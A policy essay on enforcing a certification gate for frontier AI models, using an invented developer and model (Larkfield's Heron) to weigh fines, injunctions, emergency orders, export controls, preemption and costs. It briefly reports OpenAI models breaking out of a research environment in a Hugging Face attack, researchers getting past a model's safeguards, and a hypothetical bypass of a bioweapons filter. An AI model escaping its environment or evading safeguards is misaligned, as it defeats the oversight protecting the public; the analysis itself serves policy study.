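If Larkfield gave Boyd a stricter version of Heron than the one it planned to sell, its engineers would be the first to know. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a section of the June draft that protected employees and independent contractors who reported "AI violations". State frontier laws have similar protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

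The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft but has no such section. An engineer could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, which is open to the public, but the bill would not stop Larkfield from firing her. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but not hers.

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes anonymous internal reporting channels, a ban on retaliation, and a ban on contracts that stop people from going to the authorities. These are sensible minimums, but an engineer whose shares are worth millions has a lot to lose even if she keeps her job. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. At 10%, a tip that led to a $365 million fine would earn $36.5 million. Rewards on that scale would attract some weak claims, so the regulator would need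 staff to screen them.

### How large a fine has to be

The FRONTIER Act's main fines are at most $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Under the section on licensed assessors, very large developers can be fined for breaching duties such as hiring an assessor, giving it access and answering its reports. If the assessor found Heron's safeguards inadequate and Larkfield replied on time, Larkfield would owe no fine under that section. A certification law would need a penalty for releasing a system without certification.

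Suppose Larkfield earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it from Heron. Releasing Heron three months early would bring in $2.5 billion.

| Penalty for one violation | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Share of the $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | 0.2% | 4% |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 0.7% | 15% |
| 3% of annual revenue | $1.5 billion | 3% | 60% |

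The real gain would be smaller than $2.5 billion because Heron costs money to run and some subscribers would have paid for an older model anyway. If the gain were half as large, $1.25 billion, a fine of $1.5 billion would deter Larkfield, provided it was certain to pay. A company might well hide a rigged test, though it could not hide a public launch, and if Larkfield had an even chance of escaping punishment, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion, or 5% of revenue.

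Prosecutors could also charge several violations at once. Four separate violations that each lasted a year would cost up to $1.46 billion, nearly as much as the 3% fine.

The EU caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters for a company like Tidewell, since 3% of its $5 million in revenue is only $150,000. A fixed daily fine, by contrast, can be too large for a smaller company. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would ruin Ashgrove, which has $100 million in revenue.

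Anthropic would make fines rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill instead sets a penalty of "at least" $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity, so a court could go higher. A certification law could also make a company give up everything it earned from an uncertified model and pay a fine, so the penalty would automatically grow with the incentive to break the rule.

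The European Commission can impose fines itself, and companies can appeal to the EU's courts. An American agency might have to sue, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by having the Attorney General bring cases in court, but a case can take years.

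### Court orders and corrections

An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can work much faster than a fine. Heron brings in about $27 million a day in this example. If a judge had taken the app offline after ten days, Larkfield would have earned about $274 million from it instead of $2.5 billion, and attackers would have had ten days with the faulty filter instead of three months.

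Anyone who asks an American court for an injunction usually has to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. That would be hard to prove for Heron, because nobody knows whether an attacker is about to use it. The FRONTIER Act drops this requirement when the government enforces an emergency order. A certification law could do the same for uncertified releases, so the judge would only have to decide whether the system has a certificate.

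Smaller problems need a corrective order. Under the July text, an assessor could recommend that Larkfield fix the filter, but nobody could make Larkfield do it unless the danger became imminent. Trahan's November revisions provide for corrective orders, though the details could still change before the full text appears. To be useful, an order would have to name the flaw, set a deadline, and specify the test for whether Larkfield had fixed it. It should also carry its own daily fine.

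### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the House bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed assessor would have 72 hours to refer such a risk, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. Larkfield would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. If the Secretary served the order on 1 June, the longest timetable would be roughly this:

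| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 June | Larkfield's last day to apply for a hearing |
| 11 July | The Secretary's deadline to hold the hearing and decide |
| 15 July | The Secretary issues a final order, just before the provisional one lapses after 45 days |
| 13 October | The final order lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

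A final order would need a written finding with the facts behind it. The Secretary could renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary would also have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and respond within 14 days to any request from Larkfield to lift it. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

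Larkfield could not challenge a provisional order in court before a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. It could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, but Heron would stay offline during the case unless the judge decided otherwise. The judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

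The fine for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day. Heron earns $27 million a day, so Larkfield could still make money by disobeying. But anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years, which most executives would take more seriously than a fine on the company.

The Secretary could stop only the public app, so that nurses in 40 hospitals didn't suddenly lose a tool they rely on.

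An order to stop a model also works only if its developer can stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains that the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm. Congress would have to reconcile the two bills, because federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8 or another law that expressly mentioned it. A certification law would need to mention section 8 too, or Larkfield could argue that the bill had abolished the certifier's power to refuse the most dangerous models.

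The EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model is broader. The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and its measures don't expire after a fixed number of days. Before ordering any of these measures, it can negotiate with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. However, it can remove a model only from the European market.

### How the government blocked two models in June

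The US government has already used export law to force two frontier models offline. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented and notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

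The government did not publish the order, and reporters who saw it stressed different things. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not justify the need for restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, says Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He seems to have given no evidence for this risk.

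On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision, and that the law did not require them to.

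This episode shows that the government can act within a day if one official has the power to do so, and how easily an official could misuse that power. A company that is losing millions of dollars a day has a strong reason to accept almost any terms, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat, because section 8 is exclusive only for imminent catastrophic risks, and Lutnick gave a different reason.

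In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Who should hold the power to block

Anthropic's framework, published the same month, offers legislators several designs that they can combine. An agency would review companies' reports and look for one of four violations:

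- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

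Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for every remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but any restriction it imposed would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. It would also have to hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standards.

Requiring the agency to treat similar models alike would be a good protection against favouritism. If the trick that defeats Heron's filter also worked on three competitors' models, the agency could not take only Heron off the market without explaining why it treated Heron differently. This requirement would have less effect on the most capable model, which has no equivalent to compare it with.

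Requiring a court's approval for every enforcement action would protect companies best, but a judge might need weeks to understand the evidence. Under section 8, Larkfield could lose 45 days of Heron's revenue, about $1.2 billion, before it could challenge the Secretary's judgment in court. Anthropic's emergency option is a better compromise. If a provisional order lapsed after, say, ten days without a judge's approval, officials could still act the same day, but a dishonest one could cause only about $274 million in losses.

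A regulator might also fail to act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office of the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Commerce Secretary, who would issue emergency orders, has to consult this official but can ignore the advice. A Secretary who didn't want to upset the industry could decline to act on an assessor's referral.

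Refusal by default limits this danger before release, but after release someone has to act. The law could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within three days, and let the assessor take the evidence to court if the Secretary does not.

### Free speech and other legal objections

A developer could argue that a certification requirement is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts almost never allow prior restraints. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Larkfield might say that Heron's weights are a kind of code and that its answers are speech.

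Lawyers who defend such rules answer that nobody reads a file of weights to learn what its author thinks. They can also cite *Junger*, which allowed judges to consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case. Even if such output counts as speech, detailed help with a crime has weak protection. In 1997 an appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers.

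These answers are strongest when the certifier tests whether a system can help with pathogens or break into networks. They would be much weaker if it tested for political bias or offensive opinions, as China's regulators do. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend than a ban on selling an app, because researchers use weights to share and examine ideas.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. If judges applied that rule to AI, a certification law that made Larkfield prove its model safe would be at risk of being struck down, and section 8's wait of up to 45 days might be too. A careful legislator would include short deadlines and fast appeals even though courts might not require them.

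Companies could also challenge duties to publish reports. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech. Test results are more factual than opinions about hate speech, and a report sent only to a regulator raises fewer problems than one a company must publish.

Another objection to the June order is that the government stretched an old law to cover something new. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Six days after the order, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick about this new use of the law in his *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). The Supreme Court has been sceptical of agencies that find major new powers in old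 statutes, so Congress should explicitly grant any power to block a model.

### Ways around the rule

**Splitting the company.** Larkfield could sell Heron to a new firm run by its former employees. An emergency order under section 8 would still apply, because it binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helps them. It also covers fine-tuned copies of Heron, and models that those parties later train largely on its outputs. But it would not bind an unconnected competitor that distilled Heron independently. If the competitor's copy took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it would not be a frontier model, so the Secretary could not issue an order against it. A certification law should let the regulator name such copies directly.

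A developer that understates its compute by hiding part of a training run may avoid the law altogether for a while, but the cloud provider's bills and reports from employees can reveal the missing compute. The penalty could then be large, since the company would have missed every duty and each carries a separate daily fine.

**Launching abroad.** Larkfield could release Heron first in a country without a certification rule, and Americans could reach it through a VPN. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment covers foreign as well as interstate commerce, so its duties would apply to an American company that tried this. A certification law should use the same definition. But a foreign company with no American offices, customers or bank accounts could ignore the fines.

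**Foreign open-weight models.** If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, an American regulator can't order the company to stop and couldn't collect a fine. The regulator could forbid American companies to host the model or sell products built on it. That would keep the model away from most ordinary users, but not from an attacker who downloads the weights and has enough chips to run them. Openly released models are on average only about four months behind the best closed ones, so certification can delay such an attacker's access to a new capability only briefly.

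### Cloud providers, app stores and government buyers

A regulator could ask other companies to check for a certificate before they carry a model.

| | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Sales of an uncertified model through their own catalogues, and large services whose owners they know | A customer who quietly runs downloaded weights on rented chips, or anyone with their own chips |
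| App stores | Most phone downloads | Use through a web browser or another company's product |
| Government buyers | Use by public agencies | Use by anyone else |

Cloud providers have the most influence because few companies can serve millions of users without them. A 2024 Senate bill (GovInfo) would have put cloud computing services and certain chips under the same oversight as frontier models. But a provider can't easily tell which model a customer is running without inspecting private data, so the law should require it to act only on what it knows or what the regulator tells it. The law should also define these duties clearly. Mayer Brown notes that the June order left cloud companies uncertain, because the controls covered access to a model as well as the model itself.

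App stores can remove an app within hours, which would help during the ten days before a judge rules, but Larkfield's subscribers could still open Heron's website.

Public procurement is the easiest tool to adopt, since a government can choose what it buys without regulating anyone. It works well on companies that want large government contracts but has hardly any effect on those that sell only to consumers. Khan warns that OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated systems depends on evaluation methods that don't exist yet.

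### Federal law and state enforcement

If federal officials are slow or unwilling to act, states may be the only other enforcers. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules. They could opt in to receive reports, then sue for the same fines and injunctions as the US Attorney General. But once the federal government had sued a company over a violation, no state could start its own case about it, and any existing state case would pause until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it first and then settle for a small sum.

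The bill would also bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The auditing and verification category expressly includes any requirement to get certification or other approval before releasing a model. Congress would therefore prohibit states from requiring certification but would not require it itself. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Lawyers would probably argue over whether an obligation that a state had already imposed counts as "new".

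This override is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date, whereas the draft's would have lapsed after three years.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues for a single national rule in the findings of his draft statute. He says that differing state rules on the design, testing and release of models burden interstate commerce and fragment safety practices, and that startups and open-source developers suffer most. The argument has some force for certification, since certifiers in fifty states could reach different verdicts on Heron. It is weaker when the national rule requires less than the state rules it replaces.

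Anthropic would let Congress override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework, and only for the specific functions those rules cover. The SAFE AI Act would leave states more freedom. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so states could add stronger protections. Some Republicans also object to overriding state law. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

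Under the FRONTIER Act, states could still decide which AI systems their own agencies buy, and regulate the people and organisations that use AI, provided they placed no obligations on developers. California could therefore refuse to buy uncertified systems for its public hospitals. It might also be able to ban private hospitals from using uncertified systems to sort patients, though Larkfield would surely argue in court that this was in effect a certification requirement.

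## Whether a gate is worth its costs

Larkfield's own testers found the flaw in Heron's biological-weapons filter before the release date, so the company doesn't need a regulator to find it. The case for a gate is that Larkfield might release Heron anyway, and that nobody could undo the result.

Suppose the repair takes four weeks. Heron would bring in about $27 million a day, so waiting would cost Larkfield about $770 million in revenue, and more if a competitor launches in June and some subscribers never come back. Most of the benefit would go to people who have no contract with Larkfield and might otherwise die in an epidemic. Larkfield's directors could want to fix the filter and still decide that they can't afford to be the only company that waits. If every developer has to meet the same standard, a company that delays a release to make a repair no longer loses customers to competitors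 that skip it.

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that companies already have good reasons to police themselves. Without any government order, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, and gave a few companies access so that they could improve their defences. But this example concerns one company and one model, and a company running out of money might have decided differently.

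Disclosure laws don't solve this problem, because they leave the decision with the developer. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wants CAISI or licensed assessors to judge whether to block a model before it is released. He would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use new models first.

Some safety researchers think a gate at release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment, which supports his view. A certificate for public release would not have prevented that attack, so this objection is an argument for controlling risky internal uses as well as release.

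### How Anthropic came to support a gate

Anthropic did not always want the government to have the power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024, because nobody then knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had seen that low-value requirements in its own safety policy could take up 95% of the compliance work while the policy missed some of the biggest risks. Amending a law takes much longer than rewriting a company policy.

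Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the published evidence to show which risks needed binding rules. Amodei thinks Mythos Preview showed that hacking is one of those risks. He now wants mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, and a power to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

His earlier worry still applies to part of this plan. The plan covers four risks, and he treats only the cyber risk as already demonstrated. He expects biological risks soon and serious risks from autonomous AI not long afterwards. Rigid tests for these expected risks could waste effort in the way he feared in 2024, which is a good reason to let an agency revise the tests. Anthropic's later draft bill also set a much higher bar for blocking a model than the essay did, so the company's support for a gate is clearer in principle than in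 the bill.

### Would certification entrench the largest firms?

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to keep out competitors. He calls the proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow down frontier companies and spare smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training costs, or cover only the most capable models.

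Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. But restaurants are much cheaper to start than AI companies, and Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require.

The fees themselves would not keep many companies from developing frontier models, because a startup that can afford to train one can afford the assessment. Three assessments a year, at about $900,000 each, would cost Ashgrove $2.7 million. That is 2.7% of its revenue, a far larger share than Larkfield would pay, but less than half a percent of the $600 million it spends on research.

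Certification costs are a greater threat to small companies that build medical or hiring tools. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), a case study of the drug company AstraZeneca, cites a European Commission estimate that certifying a system under the AI Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average, or 10% to 14% of its development cost. A legislature that wants to protect competition should therefore direct its subsidies to these companies.

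Exemptions and subsidies don't prevent large companies from shaping the standard, so this part of the capture objection still holds. Larkfield's engineers might persuade a regulator to require a filter that works only on the developer's own servers, which would shut out every openly released model, including harmless ones. Independent experts need to write the final tests, which should require such a filter only for models with dangerous abilities.

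### Staff time, public money and weeks of delay

Certification would directly affect few developers if it covered only frontier systems. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden. Officials expected it to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each. Trade groups said this estimate was far too low.

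An assessment takes more work than a report. When AstraZeneca hired auditors to review its AI governance in 2021, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even though it included no technical tests of individual models. A frontier developer might need several times as many hours, but even 10,000 hours at $200 an hour would cost only $2 million.

The government would have to spend much more than it does now. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press's figure, and thinks the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of an enlarged centre at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set it up. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. These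 figures are in the same range as the $153 million calculated earlier for 170 assessments, though none is an estimate for certifying every frontier model. A levy on the industry could easily cover such costs, since Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August.

If Congress passed the law without the funding, the queues that Sacks predicts would be likely. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen made a similar complaint about the June draft of the Great American AI Act, telling the Washington Examiner that it was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

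Delay costs developers far more than fees do. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers don't always get enough time. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

Twenty business days is four weeks, and a delay that long was estimated to cost Larkfield $770 million, more than 800 times the price of the assessment. The real loss would be smaller, because many subscribers would keep paying for an older model and Boyd could begin the assessment before Larkfield finished its own tests. Even so, a legislator who wants to reduce the burden should worry more about how long the certifier takes than about the fee.

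### Evidence from drug approval

Critics of approval rules often cite drugs that reached patients late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* describes how the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, then took years more to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article says that delays to this and related drugs cost thousands of lives a year. It is advocacy, and it doesn't name the experts behind the estimate. American doctors could also legally prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses once it was on the market. But delay can kill people, and officials get much less blame for those deaths than for a drug that does harm.

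Thalidomide shows how much harm a gate can prevent. Roughly 5,000 children in West Germany were born with injuries from the drug. The United States had more than three times as many people, so a similar rate would have meant over 15,000 injured American children. The known number of American cases was a few dozen at most, mainly because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration did not approve the application to sell the drug.

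A later reform gives better evidence on how fast an approval system should work. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The FDA had been too slow, and the reform improved matters by funding more reviewers while keeping the approval requirement.

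The comparison between drug approval and AI certification is flawed in several ways. Most of the 10 to 15 years that critics cite for developing a drug goes on laboratory work and trials, and the FDA's own review takes less than one year. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can change a model every week. Carpenter (2024) lists several reasons that drug-style approval might suit frontier AI badly, including the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about the harms, and the possibility that the harms spread from one person to another.

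Delaying an AI model also affects people differently from delaying a drug. A patient whose disease has no treatment gets no benefit until the drug arrives, but most people waiting for a new AI model can use a recent one in the meantime.

Amodei wants a gate on AI, but he also wants drug regulators to move faster. He expects AI to produce many more drugs and to make their effects easier to predict, so he thinks regulators should prepare to accept simulations in place of some experiments. The two positions are consistent, but if he is right about the drugs, a slow AI certifier would do more harm, because it could delay the models that find them.

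### When four weeks are worth it

In the invented Heron example, if the model saves 300 lives a year, a four-week delay leads to about 23 deaths it would have prevented. If the same is true of all 20 models submitted in a year, and an average of 3.4 are refused and need another four weeks each, delay leads to about 540 such deaths a year.

In return, certifiers catch 1.6 unsafe models. If each of these would otherwise stay on the market unrepaired for a year, and repairs cut the chance of an epidemic by 90%, Adler's estimate implies 90 lives saved per repaired model, and Boyd's implies 900.

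| What people would use during the delay | Lives lost to delay | Lives saved, using Adler's estimate | Lives saved, using Boyd's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | 540 | 144 | 1,440 |
| Older models that save 250 of the 300 lives | 90 | 144 | 1,440 |

If the new models have no substitute, the gate causes more deaths than it prevents on Adler's estimate. If older models are nearly as good, it prevents more deaths than it causes on both estimates. A certifier should therefore work fastest on models that can do something valuable that no earlier model could. It could also approve a version for hospitals early, where every user is known, while it keeps testing the public app.

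### Officials with leverage over companies

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) warns that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. He argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's commercial releases.

The government did something similar without a gate. Its June order against Claude Fable 5 followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the order took one product off the market for something competing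 products could also do. Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, faced no such order.

OpenAI's next model went through a milder version of the same thing. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 began with a limited preview on 26 June at the government's request, and that OpenAI did not want this to become the "long-term default". The wider launch was due on 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026). In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied having given any approval, saying none was necessary. Even so, the wait was about half as long as the EU code's 20 business days.

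Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, dislikes drug-style approval but thinks the White House's improvised system may be worse. Outsiders don't know what standard it applies, and a company has no formal way to contest a decision. A statute could require the government to publish its reasons and offer a quick appeal.

Castro's objection still has force, because a gate applies to every new model. An official who wanted to punish a company would no longer need a jailbreak report or an old export law as a pretext. Certification makes sense only with strong protections against such abuse, such as certifiers chosen by lottery and fast access to a judge.

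### Tools for defenders

A gate can also keep useful tools from the people who protect computer networks. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CyberScoop expects this to make defensive security work harder. This problem continues after the delay ends, and it would spread if certifiers pushed every developer towards stricter filters.

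Giving verified defenders a less restricted version solves much of the problem. Anthropic already does this with Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. But small organisations may have trouble getting verified, and hospitals and town councils often have the weakest defences. Castro would rather spend the effort on fixing insecure software, and governments should do that whether or not they adopt a gate.

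### False confidence

Lyons thinks a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". He argues that a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, while a language model can be asked an almost unlimited range of questions. In his view, if developers can't predict their own models' mistakes, a government programme can't either.

Drug approval also has limits. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. But Lyons's argument applies equally to a developer's decision to release a model. Larkfield can't predict everything Heron will do either, and it has more reason than Boyd to be optimistic.

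The certificate could still do harm if people relied on it too much. Suppose Heron underrates four emergency patients a day and nurses catch two of the errors, so two patients wait too long. If the certificate made nurses less careful and they caught only one error in five, about three patients would wait too long. Certificates should state plainly what the tests did not cover, and hospitals should keep measuring how often nurses correct the system.

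### Countries that don't follow

Sacks says a gate would handicap the United States because China won't adopt the same constraints. China already requires public chatbots to go through a filing procedure, although the procedure tests mainly for forbidden content. Delaying a release also delays research by less, because Larkfield's engineers can keep using Heron while Boyd tests it. Kahn suggests the government could exempt models built for national security, but thinks this would probably be a bad idea.

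Axios reported in July that Sam Altman had proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets, which would give foreign companies a reason to accept the tests as long as American models stayed ahead.

Castro's point about open weights is harder to answer, because a gate delays attackers by only a few months if they can download foreign models. The delay is worth having only if defenders use it, for instance to fix vulnerable software before everyone has the same abilities.

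### One dangerous release under other policies

Suppose Larkfield releases Heron on 1 June with the flaw. On 10 June a man with some laboratory training gets past the filter on his fiftieth attempt and copies what he needs. On 1 August someone else posts the trick online. In September the man releases a pathogen, and 2,000 people die.

| Policy | What happens on 1 June | What happens later | Would it prevent the attack? |
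|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Boyd refuses the public app | Larkfield repairs the filter | Yes, if Boyd finds the flaw and the standard forbids it |
| Transparency and incident reports | Larkfield describes the flaw and releases Heron | It reports the deaths in September | No |
| Liability and insurance | Larkfield releases Heron if it has cover | Families sue | Only if an insurer insists on a repair |
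| Emergency powers | Larkfield releases Heron | Officials take it offline in August | No, but they may stop imitators |
| A pause on frontier training | Heron doesn't exist, if the pause began early enough | Nobody gets Heron's benefits | Yes |

Transparency fails here even if everyone obeys the law, because developers report the incident only after people have died, however short the deadline. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

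A broader definition of an incident might have helped a little. The FRONTIER Act's definition (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) does not cover a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, so Larkfield would not have to report the jailbreak on 1 August. Larkfield might not owe a fine even after the deaths if its safety report was honest and its framework allowed the flaw.

Larkfield would face **liability** if the families could prove that Heron's help mattered. At $13 million a death, 2,000 deaths would cost it $26 billion, about half of the $50 billion it earns each year from all its products. The threat is much weaker for a larger catastrophe. A million deaths would come to $13 trillion, but Larkfield can't lose more than the company is worth. If that is $500 billion, then on Adler's estimate of a 1-in-10,000 chance a year, its expected loss is only $50 million a year, far less than the $770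 million it gives up by waiting four weeks.

Compulsory insurance might do better, because an insurer could refuse to cover Heron until Larkfield repaired the filter. The insurer would then be acting as a private certifier and would need the same tests as Boyd. American nuclear law combines insurance with licensing. Operators need a licence before they can run a reactor, and they must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Lyons's preference for lawsuits makes most sense for frequent, measurable harms such as bad medical advice, because courts and companies can learn from many cases.

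Emergency powers can work quickly. The government issued its order against Fable 5 three days after the model's release, and an equally fast order would have taken Heron offline before 10 June. But someone would have had to read Larkfield's report and persuade an official that a filter failing one time in fifty was an imminent danger. Officials are more likely to act on 1 August, when the trick is public and the attacker already has his instructions.

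A pause could also prevent accidents during training, which a gate at release can't. OpenAI stopped parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so a short pause by one company is possible. A long pause would require other countries to join and inspectors to be able to find hidden training runs. It would also give up the lives Heron saves, and a pause that began on 1 June would leave the existing weights in use.

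CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on AI models failed, while more modest bills, close to existing industry practice, became law. That makes a gate, like a pause, look less likely to pass, although the review ends in June 2026, before that summer's incidents.

### Policies that work together

Certification needs incident reports, since Boyd will miss some flaws and has to hear about them. It also needs an emergency power, because refusing a certificate can't help once a certified model is in use. Liability gives Larkfield a reason to keep looking for dangers that Boyd missed, so a certificate shouldn't protect the company from lawsuits. Anthropic takes the same position on federal rules in its June framework, arguing that compliance should not by itself confer immunity or even a presumption against liability.

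If Congress won't accept a full gate, it could require the safety report 30 days before release and let an agency object during that time. Larkfield's description of the flaw would reach officials on 2 May, while they could still act on it. The drug law of 1938 worked in a similar way, and this rule would carry the same risk that a short-staffed agency lets the deadline pass. It would still be much more likely to stop the September attack than a report published on the day of release.

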